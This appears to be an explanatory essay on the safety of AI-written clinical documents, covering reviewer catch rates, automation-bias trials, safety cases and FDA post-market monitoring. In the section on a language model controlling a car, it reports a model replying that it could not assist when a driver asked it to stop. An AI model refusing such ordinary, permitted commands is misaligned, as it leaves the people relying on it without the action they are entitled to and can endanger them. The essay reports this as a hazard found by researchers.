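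Even an expert may need the original records to fill gaps in an AI-written summary. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online post by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the drugs doctors had started, but didn't explain the dose of an anticonvulsant, say whether the patient had had a seizure, or give a plan to reduce the dose. The clinician could see that the reasoning was missing but couldn't work it out from the summary.

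Software can help enforce a reviewer's authority to refuse. Atiku reports that Ontario's privacy commissioner wants AI scribes to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure until someone has reviewed it. Without such arrangements, a hospital may have what *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Akgün and Akgün, 2026) calls an "epistemic placebo", which is oversight that looks good on paper but lacks a competent reviewer, a defined process, consequences for skipping it, or a record of what the reviewer decided.

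### Fifteen errors a year

Suppose the hospital's tool makes a harmful error in one draft in 1,000, or 50 a year, and the reviewers catch 70% of them. They correct 35, and 15 reach patients, three times the hospital's limit. To meet the limit, the reviewers would have to catch 90%, or the tool would have to make a harmful error in only one draft in 3,000.

A catch rate of 90% is high even for specialists. In an experiment described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, researchers put errors such as omissions and left-right confusions into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior doctors caught 80%. Review did about as well on notes produced by speech recognition, where it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a cut of about 88%, according to *For the record*. This is good evidence that review can work.

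Reviewers can also introduce errors. Nearly all the hospital's drafts are correct before review, so if reviewers introduced a harmful error into one correct draft in 10,000, they would add five harmful errors a year, which is the entire limit.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a human reviewer, like a second language model, adds little if they fail on the same cases as the first model. In the audit of 50 emergency discharge drafts, the model left something out six times. When the six doctors wrote the same notes by hand, they omitted the same item in 21 of 36 notes, according to *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. The researchers took this to mean that the items were unimportant. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the doctors and the model tended to overlook the same important items.

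### Why rare errors get through

The hospital's errors are rare, unlike the speech-recognition errors. At one error per 1,000 drafts, a doctor who reads 20 drafts a day will encounter an error about every 50 working days, so almost every careful reading will find nothing to correct.

Psychologists attribute complacency about automation to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A busy doctor has good reason to focus on something other than a tool that is nearly always right. In the survey of clinicians, those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, while those who had seen errors checked more thoroughly. A more accurate tool therefore gives reviewers less of the experience with errors that keeps them careful.

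There is little direct evidence of how far the catch rate falls as a language model's errors become rarer, but even a moderate fall could cancel out the benefit of a better tool. If the tool improved from 50 harmful errors a year to 30 and the catch rate dropped from 70% to 50%, 15 errors a year would reach patients, as before. A much better tool would still be safer overall, because with only five harmful errors a year, the hospital would meet its limit even if the reviewers caught none.

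Fluency probably makes errors harder to spot too. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model can write a wrong dose in a sentence that reads normally. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Omissions are even harder to spot because they leave no wrong text for a reviewer to notice.

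The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
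| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were single ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment how well doctors would check a page of text.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

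In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered ChatGPT advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points in each. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger.

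The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias. But the trial compared doctors given bad advice with doctors given good advice and had no group working without advice, so the benefit of good advice may account for part of the gap. The trial shows that training and freedom to ignore the model did not protect doctors from its errors, but it doesn't show that they would have done better without the model.

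Other studies have measured both benefit and harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Because every doctor answered alone first, some of the gain may have come from considering the question a second time.

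*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 260 voice consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients were randomised to take place with or without an AI assistant. The doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't, though that difference could have been due to chance. One author works for the company that makes the assistant. The unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which probably exaggerated the assistant's benefit.

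Both studies used difficult questions that doctors often need help with. A doctor checking discharge instructions usually knows the right answer or can find it in the record, and so has less to gain from the model's advice.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses published in 2026 found that doctors assisted by language models did better on average at several diagnostic tasks, though the effects varied widely and publication bias was a substantial risk. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments. The researchers found no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, as a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test could easily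 miss one wrong statement in a thousand.

### When the model does better alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to diagnose cases with or without a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted doctors. Doctors therefore gained almost nothing from using a model that outperformed them. In the newer dermatology study, assisted doctors also did no better than the model alone.

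Medical Economics reports similar results elsewhere. When AI alone did better than people, adding a person to check its work lowered performance. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. One explanation is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate.

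So doctors sometimes accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, and telling them to be more sceptical in general would reduce the first mistake but increase the second. These results come from diagnosis, where the doctor and the model both form an opinion. Much of the hospital's review is comparing a draft with an order, so reviewers should have less reason to overrule a correct draft. The hospital could test this in shadow mode by counting harmful errors before and after review.

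### Who takes the blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022), Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies. Green argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because an agency can justify a flawed tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

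Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and win public approval before they adopt it. In 2025 Green gave a practical reason to doubt that oversight works, telling the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

The first step is too strong for medical documents, since reviewers caught most of the errors in the radiology and speech-recognition studies. The second step fits Ontario well, where the minister cited doctors' review but no measurement of what doctors catch. Atiku similarly worries that rushed, unsupported review of scribes' output would concentrate responsibility on clinicians for errors that vendors and hospitals helped create.

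In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, Xu (2026) argues that language models fail the FDA's condition that a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and gives three reasons. First, the actual basis is a long series of token probabilities that no doctor can inspect, and any explanation the model writes is also generated output. Second, a citation may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim. Third, a single confident recommendation hides how uncertain the model was.

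Xu illustrates this with a hypothetical patient who needs the blood thinner apixaban. The patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of 1.7 mg/dL. The prescribing information halves the usual dose of 5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or over, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model recommends the full dose and cites a nonexistent guideline as evidence that the criteria don't apply. A hurried doctor approves it, and the patient bleeds severely.

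In this example, the doctor could not have inspected the model's computation but didn't need to, because three numbers in the record and the drug's label were enough to expose the error. Doctors can check a recommendation whenever it depends on a few facts and rules that are available to them. When it depends on a dozen considerations, Xu's objection is much harder to answer, because the doctor would have to redo the whole judgement.

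### Designing a better review

Linking each statement to its source is meant to make checking easier, but it can also lead reviewers to accept wrong answers. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when doctors thought that none of the sources supported a wrong answer from the model, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, but a passage about the right disease and the right drug seems to have persuaded doctors even though it did not prove the answer.

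Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The hospital should therefore show the exact line of the doctor's order beside each dose, so that the reviewer can compare the two numbers. A link to a ten-page leaflet would make the draft look authoritative without making it much easier to check.

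Another design makes reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the model's. Doctors who saw an AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, and several of the German trainees said they already formed their own view before asking a model. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, meaning techniques that make people stop and think, did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Writing full instructions first would also defeat the purpose of the tool. The doctor could instead spend 20 seconds listing the drugs to stop and the warnings that matter, and the software could highlight anything on the list that the draft left out.

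Warnings have the most direct experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and made three of the recommendations deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which cue helped. The three rating models may also be better at spotting planted errors than the kinds of errors they make themselves.

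A checklist can direct a reviewer's attention to omissions. In the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating doctor checks every AI-written discharge document for seven kinds of error, including contradictory instructions and missing warnings. The study has no results yet.

The hospital also has to check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. It could log how long they spend on each draft and how much they change, but *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that few edits may mean either an accurate model or a careless reviewer. To help distinguish the two, the software could plant a known error in one draft in 100, record whether the reviewer caught it, and restore the correct text before anything reached a patient. A doctor who reads 20 drafts a day would see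 a planted error about once a week, which might also help the doctor stay attentive.

There is little evidence for seeding model-written documents with known errors as a routine safeguard, but it would let a hospital measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of assuming it, at least for errors like the planted ones. If a hospital planted 500 errors a year and its reviewers caught 350, it could estimate their catch rate for such errors at between about 66% and 74%. If reviewers caught only 60%, the hospital would need a tool that made no more than one harmful error in 4,000 drafts.

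## What does a safety case add to a checklist?

By now the hospital could have a program that compares doses with the doctor's order, thousands of graded test drafts, and reviewers whose catch rate it has measured. A checklist would confirm that each of these exists, but not that together they keep harmful errors within the limit of one in 10,000. To show that, someone has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

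### From a reactor fire to a diagram

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators were moving from detailed rules to goals, and operators had to show how they would meet those goals. The people who build and run a plant usually know best how to make it safe, and detailed rules can lag behind the technology. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988 and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

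In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the company Adelard developed two ways to set out the reasoning in a safety case explicitly as a diagram, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020, *Safety Cases*). They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, illustrates the parts of a safety case with an insulin pump. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, here that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The context specifies which pump is meant, what counts as routine use, and how far the makers must reduce the risks for the pump to be adequately safe. The argument is the reason to believe the claim, here that the makers have dealt with every known hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection). The evidence, such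 as test results, must support a smaller claim about each hazard.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. In Hawkins's pump example, the list of hazards left out allergic reactions, which earlier pumps had caused, so Hawkins adds that hazard and a new claim that needs its own evidence. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose battery has enough charge for the flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". An uncalibrated monitor's reading doesn't show that the battery is full, even though it may well be.

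### A small case for the hospital

The hospital's top claim is that at most one in 10,000 sets of instructions that patients receive will contain a harmful error. The context is adult discharges at this hospital, one version of the tool with fixed settings, and a doctor who reviews every draft. The settings belong in the context because they can matter more than the choice of model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes a test of 34 models on 200 radiology questions under six conditions, including with and without retrieved documents. The condition explained more of the variation in every safety measure than model family did.

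The argument divides harmful errors into two groups. A conventional program blocks drafts with the wrong drugs or doses. For other harmful errors, such as a missing warning, the hospital relies on the model making them in at most one draft in 1,000 and on doctors catching 90% of them, the share needed to meet the limit. The figures below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Matching checklist item |
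|---|---|---|---|
| Doses: patients receive only the drugs and doses on the doctor's order | Verification of the checking program | Unless the doctor changes the order after the program has run | "Dose check installed" |
| Other errors: at most one draft in 1,000 contains one | No harmful errors in 3,000 shadow drafts | Unless the graders overlooked missing warnings | "Tested on real cases" |
| Review: doctors catch at least 90% of those other errors | Doctors caught 452 of 500 planted errors (90.4%) | Unless the planted errors were easier to spot than the ones that remain | "A clinician reviews every draft" |

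The claim about review is the weakest, although its evidence looks good. Suppose the planted errors were 400 wrong doses, of which the doctors caught 392, and 100 missing warnings, of which they caught 60. The program already blocks wrong doses, so the doctors add almost nothing by catching them, and the claim depends on their 60% catch rate for missing warnings. At that rate, four drafts in 10,000 would reach patients with a harmful error, or 20 a year instead of five.

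The graders who checked the test drafts may have had the same blind spot. If they also overlooked 40% of missing warnings, the 3,000 clean drafts would rule out only error rates above about one in 600, and as many as 33 harmful errors a year could reach patients.

All three checklist items would still be ticked. The hospital could add an item requiring doctors to catch 90% of missing warnings, but somebody would first have to realise it was needed. Whether it is needed depends on how the safeguards work together. At a hospital without a dose-checking program, for example, how often doctors catch wrong doses would matter a great deal.

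### A language model in a car

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (June 2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues tried to argue for the safety of a language model that controls a car. They used Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which one program transcribes the driver's speech and a language model picks a command for the car, such as stopping or changing lanes.

They considered one hazardous event, delayed steering, with two possible causes. The model might respond too slowly, or it might not do what the driver intended, which a car-industry standard for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, treats as a failure of "value alignment". They argued that enough computing power, a fast model and continuous testing should prevent delays, and that careful choice of a model, evaluation and guardrails should prevent misalignment. To see whether the evidence supported this, they spoke 30 commands to the system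 with each of four models.

Slow responses were a serious problem. GPT-5.2 took an average of 3.1 seconds to turn speech into a command, and a car at 100 km/h travels 86 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, once took 105 seconds, in which the same car would travel nearly three kilometres. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds, but when the driver said "Stop here please", it replied that it could not assist.

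The transcription also sometimes failed. In one run it missed all of "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the left lane. In another it reduced "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" to "you", and Gemini still chose to stop. A test that counted only correct actions would have scored the second run as a success, although the model had received almost nothing of what the driver said.

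Both branches of the argument therefore failed. The measured delays contradicted the claim about speed. On alignment, the errors meant that a manufacturer would have to adapt the model to the car, and the researchers could not say how a safety monitor would work. The manufacturer also has little control over how the developer trained the model.

Feakins and colleagues suggest further training for the specific vehicle, smaller or more efficient models, adversarial testing, and monitoring while the car is running. They would also treat refusals, and actions based on badly garbled speech, as hazards in their own right. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests specifying the values a model should follow. A manufacturer could do this with a system prompt without making the car respond any sooner, and the researchers note that this approach is untested in safety-critical settings.

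Thirty commands per model are enough to show that these failures happen but too few to show how often, and the researchers claim only that they happen. Newer models have since replaced all four, and the test set-up may have caused some of the delay.

### What a fuller argument includes

The hospital's small safety case doesn't cover who suffers the errors. It could meet its limit even if all five harmful errors a year fell on patients who read little English. The BIG argument would expose this, because it places the safety argument inside an ethical one about whether the benefits and risks are shared fairly.

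BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the ethical, social and technical reasoning. A grounded case follows established practice by starting from hazards in a particular setting. The full structure has four linked arguments, which cover the ethics of using the system, the safety of the whole system, and the safety of any purpose-built and general-purpose models inside it.

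Habli and colleagues illustrate the purpose of these links with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one type of drug can harm patients. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers traced this hazard back to the model's training, then reduced the figure to 8% by adding a penalty for sudden changes and altering the inputs. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but working through the safety argument led the researchers to change the system itself. A hospital that rents its model would have to ask the developer for such a change or add its own check.

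The BIG argument widens the scope of a safety case, while *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates for building one. The researchers reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing whether the baseline was safe. Many didn't state how recent or independent their evidence was. The templates therefore require authors to name any comparison system and threshold, set standards for the evidence, and list the changes that would call for a new check.

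One type of safety case argument, called "guideline-based," is essentially a checklist. It has two premises: the system follows a given safety framework, and no system that follows that framework poses unacceptable risks. Stating the second premise explicitly shows that it needs its own evidence. That premise would be hard to defend for ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no error limit.

Lee and colleagues tried their method on a government system in which GPT-4o replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts. There are no "correct" scores, so they claim only that one person and the model are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. On 200 synthetic bids, a person and the model gave inconsistent reviews 2.8% of the time and two people did so 3.0% of the time, both below the 5% limit. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system. But two reviewers with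 the same prejudice against small firms would also give consistent reviews. Consistency data therefore can't rule out the defeater "unless both reviewers make the same mistake", which undercuts the conclusion.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached. People who set out to show that a system is safe will probably find some evidence for it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that avoiding this bias when writing a safety case is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

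A safety case can also be written mainly to win approval. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

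But defenders' best example comes from the same review. Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Hawkins takes this to mean the process needs to change. In his method, developers look for challenges to the argument each time they add a level to it, while they can still change the design, and they record how they answered each one. An independent reviewer then examines the result.

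*Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares defeaters to hazards and recommends searching for them just as deliberately, to counter confirmation bias. This is good advice, but the tools for following it are still at an early stage. Gohar and colleagues built their classification of defeaters from only six safety arguments, because few are public. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) still describes the handling of defeaters as ad hoc and proposes a standard form for recording them.

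Other defenders doubt that confirmation bias is specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, asked why the people who assess civil aircraft don't suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another thread on the same list, saw no difference in how assessors worked with and without safety cases, and knew of companies that presented the same case under both systems. These experienced engineers' impressions suggest that bias may be a risk in any approval process, which does little to reassure someone who has to rely on a safety case.

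A neat argument can create false confidence even when every part is honest. If the hospital were 95% confident in each of its three sub-claims, its confidence in all three together could be as low as 85%. Some researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole case, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of a formula usually offer only one example in which its answer looks plausible.

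The most damaging criticism of safety cases is that nobody has shown they reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work at York, where much of the method originated, concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is "weak" and consists largely of interviews and accounts of successful projects. They reply that the same is true of most safety activities, because serious accidents are rare and no company will build a system twice to compare methods. They argue that it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, such as strict standards for each industry. They sketch a study that would compare a safety case, a hazard log and the paperwork required by an aviation software standard, and count software-related safety events over five years of operation. They are unsure whether industry would pay for it.

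### Have AI developers borrowed only the name?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, and the UK AI Security Institute studies them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026) that this work departs from the practice that made safety cases worth borrowing.

Their main complaint is that the AI proposals mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers in established industries begin the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. The proposals also treat a model as safe because its developer has tested it and found no serious problem. Nobody would accept that reasoning for an aircraft engine, they argue. An engine is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and tests are one part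 of the evidence for that.

They also object to the choice of hazards. One influential proposal considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A wrong dose of a blood thinner would fall far below that threshold, so a developer's safety case could be sound for the hazards it covers and still be of little use to the hospital. In another proposal, they found test results placed directly beneath a claim, with no argument for why the results supported it.

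Feakins, Habli and Morgan also respond to Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so the complaint applies to the AI versions and not to the original method. This fairly answers the criticism that written cases are formalities, but it doesn't remove the temptation to collect only favourable evidence.

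AI developers can defend some of the departures. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they can't list every hazard at the start. But they can choose training data and methods with known hazards in mind, as the sepsis researchers did, and record their reasons.

### When the statistics are thin

A safety case can reduce what 3,000 clean drafts need to establish, though it can't make them as strong a test as 30,000. Once engineers have verified the dose check, the drafts are needed only as evidence about the remaining errors, and doctors' review covers part of the gap between one error in 1,000 drafts and one in 10,000.

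With a 60% catch rate, that still isn't enough. The case would support a limit of four harmful errors in 10,000, and only if the graders had noticed every missing warning. This doesn't prove that the tool is unsafe. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) notes that some systems are acceptably safe even though the argument for their safety has many gaps. The tool's true error rate could be far below one in 1,000, but the hospital has no grounds for claiming that it is.

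The hospital can use the argument to see which further evidence would be easiest to gather. If doctors kept catching 60% of missing warnings, it would need about 12,000 clean drafts to meet its limit. It could instead improve the review, for example by having doctors list the important warnings before they see the draft, and then test the new review by removing warnings from more drafts. Catching all 29 of 29 missing warnings would support a catch rate of at least 90%. Doctors who catch 99% would pass this test about three times in four.

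If the hospital wanted to start before then, a named person would have to accept the remaining risk. British safety law often requires organisations to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would take money or effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The hospital would struggle to argue this if it had not yet run a test with a few dozen planted errors. It could also limit the tool to 12,500 discharges a year, which would keep the expected number of harmful errors to five, but each of those patients would still face four times the risk the hospital had deemed acceptable.

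## What keeps a system safe after it is released?

The hospital's safety case covers one version of the tool, used for adult discharges, with a doctor reviewing every draft. All three can change within months of release, sometimes without anyone at the hospital deciding to change them.

The developer may replace or retire the foundation model, and a hospital that rents the model can't keep the old one running. The hospital's test results then apply to a model it no longer uses.

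Users also find new ways to use the tool. A doctor who likes it may try it for children, whose doses often depend on weight, or use it to answer a patient's question. The patients and documents change too. The pharmacy may start stocking a new anticoagulant, or an update to the record system may move the list of stopped drugs to a page the tool doesn't read. When such changes gradually make the tool perform worse, engineers call it drift.

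The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A company that needs to change a device after release generally has to apply again.

### Approving a change in advance

To avoid repeated applications, a company can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device. The agency calls this a predetermined change control plan. The first ones appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan works like this:

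1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol that sets out the data it will use, the tests it will run, the pass mark, and how it will release the update and tell users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the company makes a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company releases it and keeps the records, without a new application. If it fails, the company keeps the old version.

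This suits a company whose software reads X-rays and needs retraining for a new brand of scanner. The company knows what will change, chooses when, and can test the new version on images with known diagnoses.

A provider that builds on another company's model may have none of these advantages. It can't list changes that the supplier hasn't announced. It may not know that the model has changed, because vendors of continuously updated systems sometimes don't disclose even a precise version number (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*). If the new model fails the tests after the supplier has withdrawn the old one, the provider can't switch back.

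The change may also be much broader than retraining for a new scanner. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a supplier's model can influence a device's refusals, content policies and output format. An update that made a model more cautious about opioids might improve a public chatbot but cause the hospital's tool to leave a painkiller off a discharge sheet.

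A provider could write a plan that covers any new model from its supplier. But the new model could differ from the old one in any way, so the tests would have to catch every kind of fault. Showing that the new model met the hospital's limit would again take about 30,000 error-free drafts.

The FDA has asked how companies could detect suppliers' updates, for instance through contracts and technical controls. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises companies to negotiate advance notice and "version pinning", where the supplier keeps providing the same version. Its author, a consultant, had earlier proposed rerunning a fixed test every night. If that test used 300 stored records and an update raised the harmful error rate to one in 1,000, the first run would have only a 26% chance of containing such an error, and later runs on the same records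 would do little to improve the chance of finding one.

But a nightly test can reveal an update even if it finds no errors. If the wording of most drafts differs from the previous night's by more than the usual variation between runs, something has probably changed, and the hospital can pause the tool and call the provider. Patil and colleagues suggest that researchers studying such systems keep a frozen sample of outputs where possible, and a hospital could use one for this comparison.

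### Three ways to watch a device

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also covers what happens after a generative AI device goes on sale. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible monitoring methods. The last two columns apply them to the hospital.

| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss |
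|---|---|---|
| Periodic re-benchmarking: repeat standard tests against pass marks set in advance | A new model that does worse on the test cases | Problems with drugs or patients that the test cases don't include |
| Clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs | Any error the clinicians can recognise | Rare errors, possibly for months |
| Monitoring for drift: watch for signs of declining performance | A sudden change in something software can count | Errors that leave those counts unchanged |

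Suppose clinicians review 100 of the hospital's roughly 960 drafts a week, and the tool's harmful error rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. They would need 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful error, and by then the tool would have produced about 29.

Counting the drafts that the dose-checking program blocks can reveal a problem much faster. If it normally blocks 1% of drafts, or about ten a week, a week with 20 would be hard to explain by chance. The hospital would know within days that something was wrong with the doses, but the count would not detect missing warnings.

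### Should monitoring replace some of the proof?

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after release. Innolitics, which helps companies bring such devices to market, considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring after release can find failures that nobody predicted.

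The American Hospital Association has suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, 24x7 reports. The FDA's advisory committee agreed that companies should propose a monitoring plan before release, and thought it could matter most when little is known about the foundation model. The committee's support for monitoring does not necessarily mean that companies could do less testing.

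Innolitics is right that monitoring would produce more evidence, and more relevant evidence, but a wrong dose in a released product may reach a patient. If the hospital released its tool after 3,000 error-free drafts and relied on 100 reviews a week to find any remaining errors, the 29 harmful drafts in the example above would go to doctors for approval, and patients would take home any that the doctors missed. Shadow deployment would provide much of the same evidence about current patients and records without that risk, because nobody uses the drafts, but for the same reason it can't show how doctors and patients behave when they do.

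The exchange makes the most sense for devices whose errors are mild, reversible and quickly noticed. It also needs a threshold, set before release, at which the company must withdraw the device. Without one, a company could keep selling the device while collecting evidence that it causes harm.

Monitoring also depends on who does it. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same outlet that vendors should make sure their products keep working well. In her experience, this is "not always happening". The FDA has asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter. In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted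 manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies opposed new requirements, MedTech Dive reported.

The FDA may not have the legal power to make the exchange work. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring may require new authority, whereas those for testing before release seem to fit existing processes. Under current quality rules, a company has to verify a released device again when it changes the design. Those rules might not require the company to retest a device that gets worse for another reason, such as a hospital reorganising its records. The FDA's paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority it would need.

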